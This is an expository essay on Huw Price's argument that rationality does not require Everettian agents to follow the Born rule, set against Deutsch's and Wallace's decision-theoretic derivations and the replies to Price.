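# Huw Price's objection to deriving the Born rule from rational choice in many-worlds quantum mechanics

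## How is the Born rule supposed to follow from rational choice?

The Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement results in quantum mechanics. A quantum state assigns each possible result a complex number, its amplitude, and the rule sets the probability of that result equal to the squared magnitude of the amplitude. Textbooks usually present the rule as a separate postulate. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that people who believe in many worlds don't need the postulate, because a rational agent who accepts the rest of the theory has to act as if the rule were true. The philosopher David Wallace later turned this reasoning into a formal proof, and the result is known as the Deutsch–Wallace argument. In *Decisions, Decisions* (2008), the philosopher Huw Price denies that rationality requires agents to act this way.

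### Branches and their weights

The Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum states, is deterministic, so the present state of an isolated system fixes its state at every later time. Many textbooks add a second process, collapse, in which a measurement replaces the state at random with one that corresponds to a single result. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed leaving collapse out. On the Everett interpretation, the Schrödinger equation applies to everything, including observers, and every possible outcome of a measurement occurs.

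Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, applies this to someone who looks at Schrödinger's cat, which is in the superposed state α|alive⟩ + β|dead⟩. A person who looks at a live cat ends up seeing a live cat, and a person who looks at a dead one ends up seeing a dead one. It follows from the equation that a person who looks at the superposition ends up in the state α|alive; sees alive⟩ + β|dead; sees dead⟩. The observer now has two ordinary states side by side and doesn't see a blurred cat in either. Soon the whole planet also has two such states, because the cat affects the air and everything else around it whether or not anyone looks.

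Decoherence, a process in which the surroundings record the cat's condition many times over, keeps the two parts from interfering with each other. Each part, called a branch, then develops by the usual rules as if the other were absent. Branching also happens all the time outside laboratories, for example when a cosmic ray both does and does not strike a strand of DNA.

The weight of a branch is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. If |α|² is 0.9, the live-cat branch has weight 0.9 and the dead-cat branch 0.1. When a branch divides further, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original. The number of branches, however, depends on how finely the situation is described. A description at one scale may contain 100 branches and a finer one 10,000, and Wallace holds that there is not even an approximate fact about how many there are.

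### Why probability is a problem

Weights add up to one and obey the mathematics of probability, but it is much less clear that they are probabilities. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, separates two difficulties. The incoherence problem is that if both results occur, and the agent knows that they will, there seems to be nothing for the agent to be 90 per cent sure of. The quantitative problem, which remains even if the first is solved, is why the probabilities should be 0.9 and 0.1 rather than one half each, given that both outcomes are equally real.

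People ordinarily decide what to do by weighing outcomes according to their chances. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003) that a convert to the Everett interpretation who can no longer do this needs some other guide, because doing nothing is also a choice. She adds that, without an interpretation of the weights, the theory predicts little more than that every possible series of results occurs in some branch, so it is hard to see how observing one particular series could support it.

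In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) postulates that branch weight is the objective probability of the records that an observer's future continuations will have, and points out that collapse theories postulate their probabilities too. Deutsch and Wallace want to do more than postulate this link between weight and probability. They want to prove it, using tools from decision theory.

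### Savage's framework

The standard version of decision theory is due to the statistician Leonard Savage. It describes a choice with three ingredients. States are the ways the world might be, as far as the agent knows, such as rain or no rain this afternoon. Consequences are the things the agent cares about, such as getting wet. An act, such as leaving the umbrella at home, settles which consequence follows in each state, so one can treat an act A as a function that takes each state s to a consequence A(s). The expected utility of the act is

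EU(A) = Σ p(s)·U(A(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of the state, U is the utility of the consequence, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose rain has probability 0.3, and the agent puts a utility of 10 on a dry walk with free hands, 8 on a walk with an umbrella and 0 on a soaking. Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has 8, so the agent should take it.

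Savage started from an agent's preferences between acts, without assuming that the agent has probabilities or utilities. He imposed conditions on these preferences. For instance, they should be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the agent should prefer an act that does better than another whatever happens. Savage proved a representation theorem from conditions like these. It states that for any agent who meets them there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function U that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

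The theorem guarantees that some p exists but does not fix which one. Wallace (2009) points out in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* that an agent who gives an apparently fair coin a 99 per cent probability of landing heads breaks none of the conditions. Most philosophers who believe in objective chances therefore assume, as a further principle and without proof, that agents who know the chance of an event should match their confidence to it. Defenders of the Everettian version claim that this match can be proved in their case.

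### Deutsch's substitution

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, considers an agent who bets on quantum measurements. The branches that a measurement will produce take the place of the states in Savage's framework. A consequence is what happens to the copy of the agent in one branch, and an act assigns a consequence to every branch. The expected utility formula has the same form, but it now sums over branches that all exist.

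The central argument of Deutsch's paper is a short calculation. The value of a bet is the sure payoff that the agent would accept in exchange for it. Suppose a bet of value V pays x₁ on one result of a measurement and x₂ on the other, and the two results have equal amplitude. Deutsch assumes that payoffs add, so raising both by a fixed amount k raises the value by k. If k = −x₁ − x₂, the payoffs become −x₂ and −x₁, and the value becomes V − x₁ − x₂. Because the amplitudes are equal, this is also the position of a banker who must pay out whatever the original player receives. Deutsch assumes that the two sides of such a bet have opposite values, so the banker's side is worth −V. Hence −V = V − x₁ − x₂, and V = (x₁ + x₂)/2. An agent who has no concept of probability therefore values the bet as if each result had a probability of one half. Deutsch described this as deriving a "tends to" from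 a "does".

Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, argued that Deutsch's derivation contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace replied that the flaw they found disappears once one states explicitly that Deutsch assumes the Everett interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, argued that five well-known derivations of the Born rule, including Deutsch's, require additivity, and that additivity is already probabilistic. Additivity is roughly the rule that the numbers for mutually exclusive results must add up to the number for their combination.

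Wallace also found a tacit premise, which he named measurement neutrality. Under this premise, the agent does not care how a device measures a quantity, as long as the state, the quantity and the payoffs are the same. This is a substantive assumption because different devices can produce very different patterns of branching. Wallace's 2009 proof replaces measurement neutrality with more basic axioms and drops Deutsch's assumption that payoffs add.

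### Wallace's axioms

In the 2009 proof, an act is a physical process that consists of preparing a system, measuring it and making the payments that follow. Wallace first makes assumptions about which acts are available. The agent can always arrange for all of their future selves to receive a given reward, and can always split into branches with any chosen weights. The agent can also erase information, so that any two situations with the same reward can be continued in ways that lead to exactly the same physical state. Finally, if an act is available, so are all acts sufficiently close to it.

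The axioms of rationality then constrain the agent's preferences among these acts. The main ones are these.

- Ordering: the agent can rank the available acts consistently, with ties allowed.
- Diachronic consistency: the agent's present preferences agree with those of their later selves. If, after an act, the later self in every branch would rather continue one way than another, the agent now prefers the plan that continues that way. If the later selves are all indifferent, so is the agent.
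- Branching indifference: the agent does not care about extra branching that changes no one's reward.
- State supervenience: preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce, and not on the route taken to them.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers one act to another, sufficiently small changes to the two acts do not upset the preference.

A further axiom makes the agent indifferent to microscopic details that make no difference at everyday scales. Probability does not appear in any of these axioms. The derivation relies most on diachronic consistency and branching indifference, which have also drawn much of the criticism.

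### The core of the proof

Start with a particle whose spin will come out "up" with amplitude α and "down" with amplitude β. Game A pays a prize on "up", and game B pays the same prize on "down". After the measurement and the payment the states are

A: α|up⟩|prize⟩ + β|down⟩|no prize⟩

B: α|up⟩|no prize⟩ + β|down⟩|prize⟩.

Now let the later self in each branch destroy every trace of the spin result and keep only the prize, or the lack of one. Writing |0⟩ and |0′⟩ for the blank records that remain, the states become

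A with erasure: α|0⟩|prize⟩ + β|0′⟩|no prize⟩

B with erasure: β|0⟩|prize⟩ + α|0′⟩|no prize⟩.

If α and β are equal, A with erasure and B with erasure produce the same state, so by state supervenience the agent must be indifferent between them. The agent's later selves do not mind the erasure, since it leaves their rewards unchanged. Erasure might cause some extra branching, so Wallace needs branching indifference here too. By diachronic consistency, the agent is therefore indifferent between A and A with erasure, and likewise for B. It follows by ordering that the agent is indifferent between A and B. Only the magnitudes of α and β need to match, because erasure can also remove a difference of phase.

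This step depends on there being many worlds. In an ordinary lottery only one result happens, so betting on the winning side leaves the agent in a different situation from betting on the losing side, even if every record of the result is destroyed. Under branching both results happen, so there is a winner and a loser whichever side the agent bets on. Price notes that Wallace treats this symmetry as an advantage, although the reality of all outcomes usually looks like the main obstacle to Everettian probability.

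Equal weights were never the hard case, though. Someone who ignores weights and treats all branches alike would accept everything so far. To get further, Wallace compares a game C, which pays the prize on a result of weight 2/3, with a game D, which has three results of weight 1/3 each and pays on two of them:

C: √(2/3)|+⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|−⟩|no prize⟩

D: √(1/3)|+⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|0⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|−⟩|no prize⟩.

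Suppose the winner in game C goes on to make another measurement, one with two equally weighted results and nothing riding on it. The winning branch splits into two, X and Y, and the state becomes

C with branching: √(1/3)|X⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|Y⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|−⟩|no prize⟩.

C with branching has the same pattern of weights and prizes as D, and erasure removes the remaining differences, so the agent is indifferent between the two. Branching indifference implies that the winner does not care about the extra split, since the winner has the prize whether or not it happens. Diachronic consistency then implies that the agent does not care about it beforehand either, so plain C is as good as C with branching. C is therefore as good as D, which means that a branch of weight 2/3 counts for as much as two branches of weight 1/3.

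An agent who cared equally about each successor would reject this step. To that agent, C with branching is clearly better than C, because it has two winners and one loser instead of one of each.

The same technique shows that two acts are equally good if each reward has the same total weight in both. Wallace then constructs utilities in the usual way. He gives the better of two rewards, R, utility 1 and the worse, S, utility 0. For a reward T between them, he finds the weight u at which the agent is indifferent between T in every branch and a bet that yields R with weight u and S otherwise. Continuity ensures that such a weight exists, and it is the utility of T. He can then replace T in any more complicated act with the equivalent bet, and compare acts by the total weight they give to R. That total is the expected utility, with branch weights in place of Savage's p(s). Agents who satisfy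 Wallace's axioms may want different things, but unlike Savage's agents, they cannot disagree about the probabilities.

### What the weights measure

The proof establishes how agents should act, but not how to interpret what they are doing when they act that way. On one reading, called subjective uncertainty, they are making a bet in much the ordinary sense. The philosopher Simon Saunders defended this view in 1998. Suppose Alice is about to measure a spin and knows that she will have one successor who sees "up" and one who sees "down". Saunders concluded that she should expect to become one of the two and be uncertain which. He ruled out expecting oblivion, because having two successors is hardly death, and expecting to see both results at once, because no one will have that experience. On this view, the weights measure Alice's uncertainty. In 2002 Wallace thought this the most promising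 answer to the incoherence problem.

Greaves denies that Alice can be uncertain about which result she will see. Uncertainty requires a fact that one doesn't know, and Greaves can find none. Alice knows the physical facts, and on the account of personal identity that both sides share, there is no further fact about which successor is really her. She should be certain that she will see "up" and certain that she will see "down". Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, still maintains that there is a fact she doesn't know. If a person is a whole history extended through time, then people whose histories have not yet diverged cannot tell which history is theirs. Even if a person exists only at a moment, an observer who keeps her eyes closed after the measurement does not know which branch she is in.

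Greaves's own proposal does without uncertainty. Alice should care about all her successors, since each is related to her as anyone's future self is to their present one. Branch weight, which Greaves calls the caring measure, is how much she should care about what happens in each branch. In Greaves's example, Alice can sign a form that will get her "up" successor force-fed olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor given chocolate. If she does not sign, nobody eats. If olives, hunger and chocolate have utilities −1, 0 and 1, and the "down" branch has weight 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not signing is worth 0, so she should sign. She uses the weights to balance one future self's interests against another's, rather than to judge which result is likelier, since both are certain.

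Greaves acknowledges that measurement neutrality loses much of its intuitive appeal on this reading. It is natural for Alice not to care how the device works if she is uncertain about a single result, but if she is providing for a population of successors, it seems she might reasonably care about how the branching happens. Greaves concludes that Everettians should accept the caring measure more or less as a primitive principle of rationality, and treat the Deutsch–Wallace argument as evidence that the principle is coherent rather than as a way to compel doubters to accept it.

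## Why does Price deny that rationality requires the Born rule?

Price thinks the argument fails because all outcomes are equally real, a feature Wallace counts as a strength. If every branch is real, agents have something new to care about, the whole set of branches, and Price argues that no principle of rationality settles what they should want for it. He begins with the more basic question of how anything like probability gets into the argument.

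### Where the uncertainty comes from

In a 2007 version of the proof, Wallace used axioms about which measurement results are "at least as likely" as which others. According to one of them, Dominance, adding results to an event makes it more likely, unless those results are certain not to happen. So "up or down" must be more likely than "up". But an Everettian could say that "up" is already certain, because it will happen in some branch, so "up or down" can't be more likely. On this view everything that can happen has the maximum likelihood, which is useless for decisions, and Dominance excludes it. Price objects that Dominance does so by assuming that likelihood comes in degrees even when all the results occur, which is what sceptics doubt.

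The 2009 axioms do not mention likelihood, so this complaint does not directly apply to them. But they rest on a related assumption, Wallace's stipulation that the agent cares only about rewards. A reward is something that a successor receives within a single branch. Much of Price's later argument concerns this stipulation.

Everettians can also fall back on an argument that the philosopher David Papineau made in 1996. He argued that nobody can explain why objective probabilities should guide choices in a single world either, so Everettians may simply stipulate that branch weights should guide choices. Price rejects the comparison. He is a pragmatist about probability, which means that he understands it through its use in decisions. He compares a probabilistic model to a map that marks drinking water in blue. Nobody needs a further reason to use the map to find a drink, because that is what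 it is for. Similarly, probabilities are for people who have to act without knowing what will happen. Everettians first have to show that agents who know everything that will happen need such numbers.

### The reincarnation example

Saunders answers that an agent about to branch should be uncertain which successor she will become. Price replies that this question is irrelevant to decision theory, which deals with what agents care about when they choose, and this need not include their own future. The theory also applies to people on their deathbeds, who make decisions about events they will never see.

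Price imagines a choice that will affect the happiness of a group of children. He knows what each option would do for each child, and he wants the greatest total happiness. He expects to die before he sees the result, but then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of the children. He still doesn't need a probability of becoming each child to make the choice. He may still care about the whole group after reincarnation, in which case it doesn't matter which child he becomes. Or he may take on the preferences of the child he becomes and lose interest in the others. But he knew all along that there would be a child with that outlook, so this gives him no reason to choose differently now. He could intelligibly decide to care only about the child he will become, and weight each child's happiness by his confidence that he will be that child, but rationality would not require him to.

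He would need probabilities if instead only one of the children were going to survive and he did not know which, because the world would then preserve only one of the things he cares about. This would be true whether or not the survivor was a reincarnation of him. Branching, however, makes real all the futures that would otherwise have been only possible. Price concludes that even if Saunders is right about uncertainty, an agent who cares about people in every branch is not obliged to base decisions on that uncertainty.

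Wallace suggests that the uncertainty need not be about the agent's own experiences, and that whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow might be just as uncertain. Price mentions this only in a footnote, where he remarks that if personal identity is not the point, defenders of the view spend a lot of time on it. The reincarnation example has less force against a version of the view that does not depend on who the agent becomes.

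### Preferences about the whole set of branches

Price prefers Greaves's caring measure because it gives the agent a stake in every branch. He would extend the measure to anyone the agent cares about, not only the agent's successors. But he thinks that accepting a stake in every branch also undermines the Born rule. In decision theory, agents can care about anything real, and on the Everett interpretation the complete quantum state, with all its branches, is real. An agent can therefore have global preferences, preferences about the whole set of branches.

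This point may seem trivial, because even in a single world, someone who cares only that something or other happens tomorrow has no use for probabilities, and nobody sees this as a problem for decision theory. The argument for the Born rule could then be restricted to agents who care about what happens within branches. Price answers that "maximise utility weighted by the Born rule" is itself a way of ranking whole sets of branches. It uses the weights to rank complete quantum states, and no uncertainty is left in that ranking. It is therefore one global preference among many, and an agent who already has a different one has no reason to switch.

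Alice's choice about olives and chocolate illustrates this. Under the Born rule, she should sign the form. But if she ranks sets of branches by how the worst-off successor fares, she should refuse, because the worst result is olives if she signs and only hunger if she doesn't. She has made no mistake about the physics, and given what she wants, it would be irrational for her to follow the Born rule.

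Greaves had considered this kind of objection, which she credits to the philosopher Adam Elga. The objection is that classical decision theory allows people to want bizarre things, so an Everettian should be allowed to rank quantum states bizarrely. She replies that a set of branches corresponds to a classical gamble, not to the result of one. Agents may rank results however they like, but the axioms restrict how they rank gambles. People accept this restriction in the classical case because the axioms are intuitive and give sensible advice, and Greaves thinks Everettians may accept it for the same reasons.

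Price denies that the single-world and many-worlds cases are parallel. In a single world, there is only the actual result and the agent's uncertainty about it, and the gamble is not a further thing to care about. He concedes that people who believe in objective chances might disagree, since an agent could care about the chances themselves. But he replies that the extra branches are central to Everett's theory rather than an optional addition to it. They also contain more of what people already care about, whereas chances are something "only a metaphysician could love".

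The last point seems to be the strongest. Greaves is right that decision theory restricts preferences as well as taking them as given, so Price's claim that rationality does not dictate preference is too quick. But her restriction applies only if a set of branches is more like a gamble than a result, whereas everything in the set actually happens. In *Worlds Galore?*, a review of the volume containing Price's chapter, Bacciagaluppi (2013) likewise describes the issue as how to set up the decision problem, rather than whether to accept a particular axiom. He also reports a remark by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold that the Born weights are, in a specific sense, the only natural ones that the mathematics of quantum states provides, but that this does not show that adopting them is rational.

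### Legless at Bondi

Price also wants to show that reasonable people might really have global preferences that conflict with the Born rule. In his main example, a shark bites off his right leg, and a hospital offers to replace it with a mirror-image copy of his left leg. There is a small risk that he will lose the other leg too, or die under anaesthetic, but accepting seems rational. On the way there, he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the good right leg from the copy and attach it to him. He will have two legs, but a twin with none will wake up in another ward, and the staff will hand the twin the consent form that "he" signed.

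Price is much less happy with this arrangement, even when he knows that he will be the one with the legs and that the other ward is in a different branch with a very low weight. He objects that the Born rule adds up gains and losses across branches, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss. He also objects that, even if adding is acceptable, the rule gives people in low-weight branches less consideration for no good reason.

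### The complaint against summing

Any rule that maximises a sum allows small gains for many people to outweigh a terrible loss for one. This is a familiar objection to maximising total welfare in a society. Price cites the case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Five lives add up to more than one, but most people find the idea abominable. An Everettian who thinks of future people in the branches as a group might therefore prefer principles of a different kind, and Price offers three samples:

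- Do no harm. The agent sets a baseline and does not knowingly let any descendant fall below it, at least not for modest advantages to others.
- Unequal good luck is less objectionable than unequal bad luck. An Everettian might play a lottery because most descendants lose only the price of a ticket, while one is certain to hit the jackpot.
- Quality can make up for quantity. In quantum Russian roulette, players stake their lives on a quantum measurement, so that they die in some branches and enjoy a prize in the others. Someone might accept having fewer surviving successors if those successors live better.

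These do not form a theory. The roulette player seems to break the first principle, and Price says that the appeal of the game has nothing to do with justice. But he only needs to show that some attractive ways of choosing do not involve a weighted sum.

A defender could reply that the axioms of decision theory are so plausible that breaking them is itself unreasonable. In response, Price imagines that he can leave $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second option is better for six children and worse for none, so it is favored by the analogue of Savage's condition that an agent should prefer an act that does better whatever happens. Price says that many people would nevertheless consider it worse, because it is unjust. Others will disagree, since the seventh child gets the same amount either way and nobody gains from equality here.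 But a parent who chooses equal shares does not seem irrational, and Price's argument needs only that. He adds that the axioms beg the question against such a parent's Everettian counterpart, because they assume that whatever an agent values lies within individual branches, while this agent values fairness between them.

At a conference in 2007, Greaves proposed a way to distinguish choices under branching from problems of justice. As Price reports, she granted that both involve many recipients, but held that what matters is that under branching all the recipients are "me", as in an ordinary gamble. Price replies that the reincarnation example has already shown that the recipients' being "me" is irrelevant, because the only self that matters to decision theory is the one making the choice. Greaves cannot appeal instead to the fact that the agent cares about all the recipients, since a parent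 with seven children also cares about all of them.

Greaves's suggestion has some intuitive support, because people readily trade one part of their life against another, as when they put up with pain at the dentist to have healthy teeth later. But the person who suffers at the dentist is still around to benefit. An unlucky successor in one branch never benefits from what a lucky successor enjoys in another, so it is not obvious that calling both of them "me" justifies the trade.

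### Why should weight matter?

On Greaves's view, an agent should care less about low-weight successors, so the comparison with children who all have equal claims may seem to miss the point. Price asks what could justify caring less. He returns to the first version of the operation, in which the surgeons copy only the leg. If all goes well, he has no reason to worry about the version of himself who lost both legs, because that person does not exist. Before the operation, he could largely ignore that person too, because he was very confident that no such person would exist. People favor what is actual over what is merely possible, and probabilities express how confident they are about what is actual. Price calls this the Credence-Existence Link.

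Someone who believes in branching cannot use this justification. If a person will be in pain in a branch of weight 0.001, the agent knows that the pain will be real. Price argues that Greaves needs a quantity that affects action in the same way as confidence that someone will not exist, even though the agent is certain that they will.

Greaves suggests saying that low-weight successors are just as real as the others, but that there is "less of" them. Price can't see why concern should depend on how much of a person exists rather than on whether the person is real. He also points out that principles against deliberate harm do not depend on how many people suffer it, so it is unclear why they should depend on degrees of existence. In practice people make exceptions to such principles, such as accepting vaccination programmes that will almost certainly injure a few people among millions. But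 this is acceptable partly because the victims are few, and under branching there is no number of victims to appeal to.

Greaves defends her primitive principle by comparing it to self-interest. On her account of personal identity, no deeper fact makes it right to care about one's future self. People who don't care are consistent, but caring still seems reasonable. She concedes that people can also consistently refuse to care about branch weight, which is the point that matters most to Price.

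She also argues that there are no sensible alternatives, because branch counting fails and other rules look arbitrary. Price agrees that branch counting fails, but replies that the lack of rival weights would matter only if agents had to maximise a weighted sum. He admits that his own principles are far from a complete guide to decisions, and that perhaps nothing rationally constrains global preferences.

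### Heretic

Two years earlier, in *Probability in the Everett World*, Price had looked for a rival set of weights. He imagined an agent called Heretic, who applies a fixed mathematical operation to the real quantum state and then uses the Born rule on the result. Suppose the real state gives "up" and "down" a weight of 1/2 each, but Heretic's altered state gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Game 1 pays a prize on "up" and Game 2 pays it on "down", so Heretic thinks she is twice as likely to win Game 2 as Game 1. Wallace would reply that the two games lead to the same state once someone erases the measurement result. This does not persuade Heretic, because erasure happens after the game and does not change what she thinks her chances were. Price concludes that Wallace can dismiss her only by assuming from the start that the real state supplies the right weights.

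Wallace calls this proposal the "fake-state rule" and says that people have often suggested it to him in conversation. He replies that it violates state supervenience, because Heretic gives the same state different values depending on how it came about.

Price had already objected to a principle of this kind. He argued that if only the overall state matters, an agent should not care whether she sees the winning or the losing result, since both belong to the same overall state, and then betting makes no sense. This objection seems to fail because state supervenience concerns how an agent ranks the acts available before the game. Each later self can still care about what happens in her own branch.

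Jansson raises a more serious problem for the axiom in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*. The axiom also covers agents who start from different states. Suppose act U in state ψ leads to the same state as act U′ in state ψ′, and V in ψ leads to the same state as V′ in ψ′. The axiom then requires anyone who prefers U to V in ψ to prefer U′ to V′ in ψ′. Jansson argues that this does not follow from the view that everything is physical, even if the laws are deterministic, because an agent's preferences may depend on her present physical state, and ψ and ψ′ can contain different records of past experiments.

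The first example concerns a coin in a single world. Cyra knows that the chance of heads depends only on the set-up of the toss, but she doesn't know what the chance is. She should bet on heads if she has seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, and on tails if she has seen only 100 with exactly the same set-up. Betting differently in the two cases is not irrational, even though the chance must be the same in both.

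In the Everettian example, Everley knows the quantum state, but nobody has told her that weights should guide her bets. She has measured 1,000 systems with two equally weighted results, + and −, and has seen + 900 times, so she now bets as if + had a probability of 0.9. Jansson argues that telling her to ignore the streak because she is in an unusual branch, as one might tell someone who knows that a coin is fair, treats branch weights as chances, which is what Wallace is trying to prove. Jansson concludes that defending state supervenience requires probabilistic assumptions, which make the proof circular.

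This is of limited help to Heretic, who distinguishes between acts that have the same starting point and the same end point, and so can't appeal to a difference in evidence. Everley faces the same difficulty. With erasure, her bets on + and − also start from the same state and end in the same state, yet she prefers the bet on +. Jansson can say that no probability-free rule forbids this preference, but it is odd for someone who is supposed to care only about the final state. The agents in Price's later paper do not have this problem. They rank whole sets of branches by how fair each set is to the people in it, so they give the same set the same rank however it came about, and thus satisfy state supervenience.

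## Does Wallace's reply about justice between branches succeed?

Price's and Wallace's chapters appeared in the same volume but partly address different versions of Wallace's argument. Price's objection to Dominance concerns the axioms of Wallace's *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2003, printed in 2007), whereas Wallace's chapter defends the newer axioms of the 2009 proof. Wallace's chapter therefore does not answer that objection, and no longer needs to, but Price's broader complaint about preferences that reach across branches still needs a reply.

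Wallace presented the proof again in his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). The mathematician André Mandolesi examined that version in two papers, both titled *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. Mandolesi (2018) cites the book's discussion of Price's proposal and quotes its defence of continuity and diachronic consistency. That defence has the same wording as in 2009, so the reply to Price probably didn't change much either.

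Mandolesi (2017) checks the formal proof and considers it mostly correct after a few repairs. For example, he adds an axiom that the agent prefers at least one act to another. Without it, an agent who is indifferent to everything would satisfy the theorem trivially, whatever weights the theorem used. According to Bacciagaluppi and Ismael's *Essay Review* of the book, critics such as Price mostly accept the mathematics but deny that the axioms are requirements of rationality.

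### Wallace's dilemma

Wallace calls Price's proposal the distributive-justice rule. An agent who follows it treats her successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and won't let one of them suffer even if the others benefit greatly. Wallace finds this too vague to assess, so he considers two ways of making it precise.

An agent who objects strongly to suffering can give bad outcomes a much lower utility, and the Born rule will then lead her to reject most of the trades that trouble Price. Wallace doesn't object to her doing this once she believes in branching, although he isn't inclined to do it himself.

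She might instead refuse to accept any weight of suffering, however small, which violates continuity. She prefers a good reward r₁ for certain to a modest reward r₂. But she prefers r₂ to any act that yields a dire punishment p with weight w and r₁ otherwise, even if w is one in a trillion. As w shrinks, this act comes arbitrarily close to r₁ for certain, so her preference for r₁ over r₂ does not survive small changes to the act that yields r₁.

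To compare the two agents, give r₁ a utility of 1, r₂ a utility of 0 and p a utility of −N. The expected utility of the risky act is

(1 − w)·1 + w·(−N) = 1 − w(N + 1),

and an agent who follows the Born rule accepts it when this is above 0, that is, when w < 1/(N + 1). If N is 99, she accepts any weight of punishment below 1 per cent. If N is 999,999, she accepts any weight below one in a million. Every finite N allows some trade-off.

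Price can accept some trade-offs. His "do no harm" principle only clearly forbids harming a descendant for modest advantages to others, and a large N will often rule that out. But he also complains that low weight is no reason to care less about someone, and a large N doesn't answer that complaint. The agent with N = 999,999 treats suffering as extremely bad, but she still accepts it when the weight is low enough.

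Wallace makes a concession to the stricter agent too. He uses continuity mainly to exclude infinite and infinitesimal differences in value, as classical decision theory does. If one allows such differences, p can have infinite negative utility, and the Born rule can be extended to this agent, though the mathematics is harder. She would always choose the act with the lowest total weight of p. This is still not quite Price's view, because she would think it much better for someone to suffer in a branch of weight 0.01 than in one of weight 0.02, and Price asks why the weight should matter at all.

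### Is continuity a requirement of rationality?

Wallace defends continuity by arguing that an agent with discontinuous preferences would have to distinguish between arbitrarily similar acts, which no physical agent can do. For example, nobody can make sure that w is exactly zero rather than extremely small. He thinks a strategy that nobody can carry out is not rational, any more than "always buy shares that are going to rise" is.

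Mandolesi replies that these limits don't make small weights unimportant. Suppose an agent bets on the measured spin of an electron prepared with spin up. She receives $1,000 on "up" and pays $1,000,000 on "down". If the preparation is perfect, there is no "down" branch and she is certain to gain $1,000. But any real preparation is slightly imperfect and produces a "down" branch of some tiny weight. An agent who already accepts the Born rule can ignore that branch, but one who doesn't may turn the bet down, reasoning that nearly every act she could actually be performing ruins one of her successors. Telling her that the branch is negligible would be circular, since the proof is supposed to establish this.

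Mandolesi seems to be right, but his point also counts against the strict version of Price's principle. If every act produces some low-weight branch in which someone suffers terribly, an agent who forbids all such acts can't do anything. Mandolesi accepts that agents in this position might be indifferent between all their options. The strict version therefore gives no guidance, whether or not rationality requires continuity.

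The physicist Adrian Kent argues in *One world versus many* (2009) that Wallace's agents need more precision than they can have. On Wallace's account, branches have no sharp boundaries, so even the total weight of an outcome is defined only to within a small range. Yet the ordering axiom requires agents to rank every pair of acts, and for some pairs the ranking will depend on an arbitrary choice of boundaries. Treating these pairs as ties could violate transitivity, because an agent might have no clear preference between any two neighbors in a long series of acts but a clear preference between the first and the last.

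Kent adds that expected utility can depend heavily on branches of tiny weight. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰ lowers the expected utility of a bet by 100,000, which may be far more than everything else at stake. Wallace can answer that his model is an idealization, and he admits it is artificially precise. But then it is harder for him to argue against discontinuous preferences by saying that nobody could act on them exactly. He concedes that one might relax continuity on these grounds, though he doesn't think it justified.

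### Seven branches instead of seven children

Price's example of the seven children causes a different problem for the dilemma. Neither he nor Wallace works it out for branches, but this is easy to do. Suppose an agent will have seven successors in branches of equal weight. The equal option gives each of them $1,000. The unequal option gives six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. Under the Born rule, the unequal option is better by

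(6/7)·[u($1,100) − u($1,000)],

which is positive for every utility function that increases with money. An agent who prefers the equal option therefore can't be a Born-rule agent with unusually cautious utilities.

She doesn't have to violate continuity either. For example, she might rank acts by the average payoff minus three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the payoffs are spread. She would use branch weights to calculate both. The equal option then scores 1,000. The unequal option has an average of about 1,086 and a standard deviation of about 35, so it scores about 981. These scores change only slightly when the weights change slightly, and they stay the same when extra branching leaves the payoffs unchanged.

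Only diachronic consistency could make her preference irrational. Suppose all seven successors have $1,000, and six of them are then offered another $100. Each of the six would rather take it, and it makes no difference to the seventh. Diachronic consistency then requires the original agent to prefer the unequal option. Wallace's reply to Price relies on utility functions and continuity, so it does not address this kind of fairness.

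Wallace could give a reply similar to his answer to Elga's variety preference, and say that getting $1,000 when other successors get more is a different reward from getting $1,000 when they all do. But then the value of a reward would no longer depend only on what happens within one branch.

### Do agents have to agree with their later selves?

Wallace argues that without diachronic consistency there could be no agents at all, because carrying out a decision takes time, and people whose preferences don't stay consistent for that long can't carry out anything. He accepts there are exceptions, such as someone who asks a friend not to let her order another glass of wine after her second. But he thinks people don't generally consider such inconsistency rational, and that it makes sense only against a background of agreement. She relies, for instance, on the friend's later self to keep the promise.

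He also grants that if branching were rare, someone might send a copy of herself to do an unpleasant job and take steps to stop the copy from shirking. He considers this arguably callous but not irrational. Everettian agents, however, branch trillions of times a second. He illustrates constant conflict with a joke proposal by the philosopher David Albert, that agents should care more about branches in which they are fatter. Such an agent would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to diet, and would have to hire minders to make them comply.

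The agent who prefers equal shares has a milder version of this problem. Six of her successors want an extra $100 that she would rather they didn't have. If she can fix the payments in advance, as a parent does in a will, she doesn't need minders.

Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, defends an agent of this kind, called the Egalitarian. The Egalitarian prefers a bet that pays $2 or $3, with equal weights, to one that pays $1 or $4. Both pay $2.50 on average, and Finkelstein stipulates that the value of money to this agent is the number of dollars, so the preference violates the Born rule. But Wallace's theorem derives utilities from preferences, and this preference fits other utilities too. If the utility of money is its square root, the first bet is worth (√2 + √3)/2, or about 1.57, and the second (1 + 2)/2, or 1.5, so a cautious agent who follows the Born rule would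 make the same choice.

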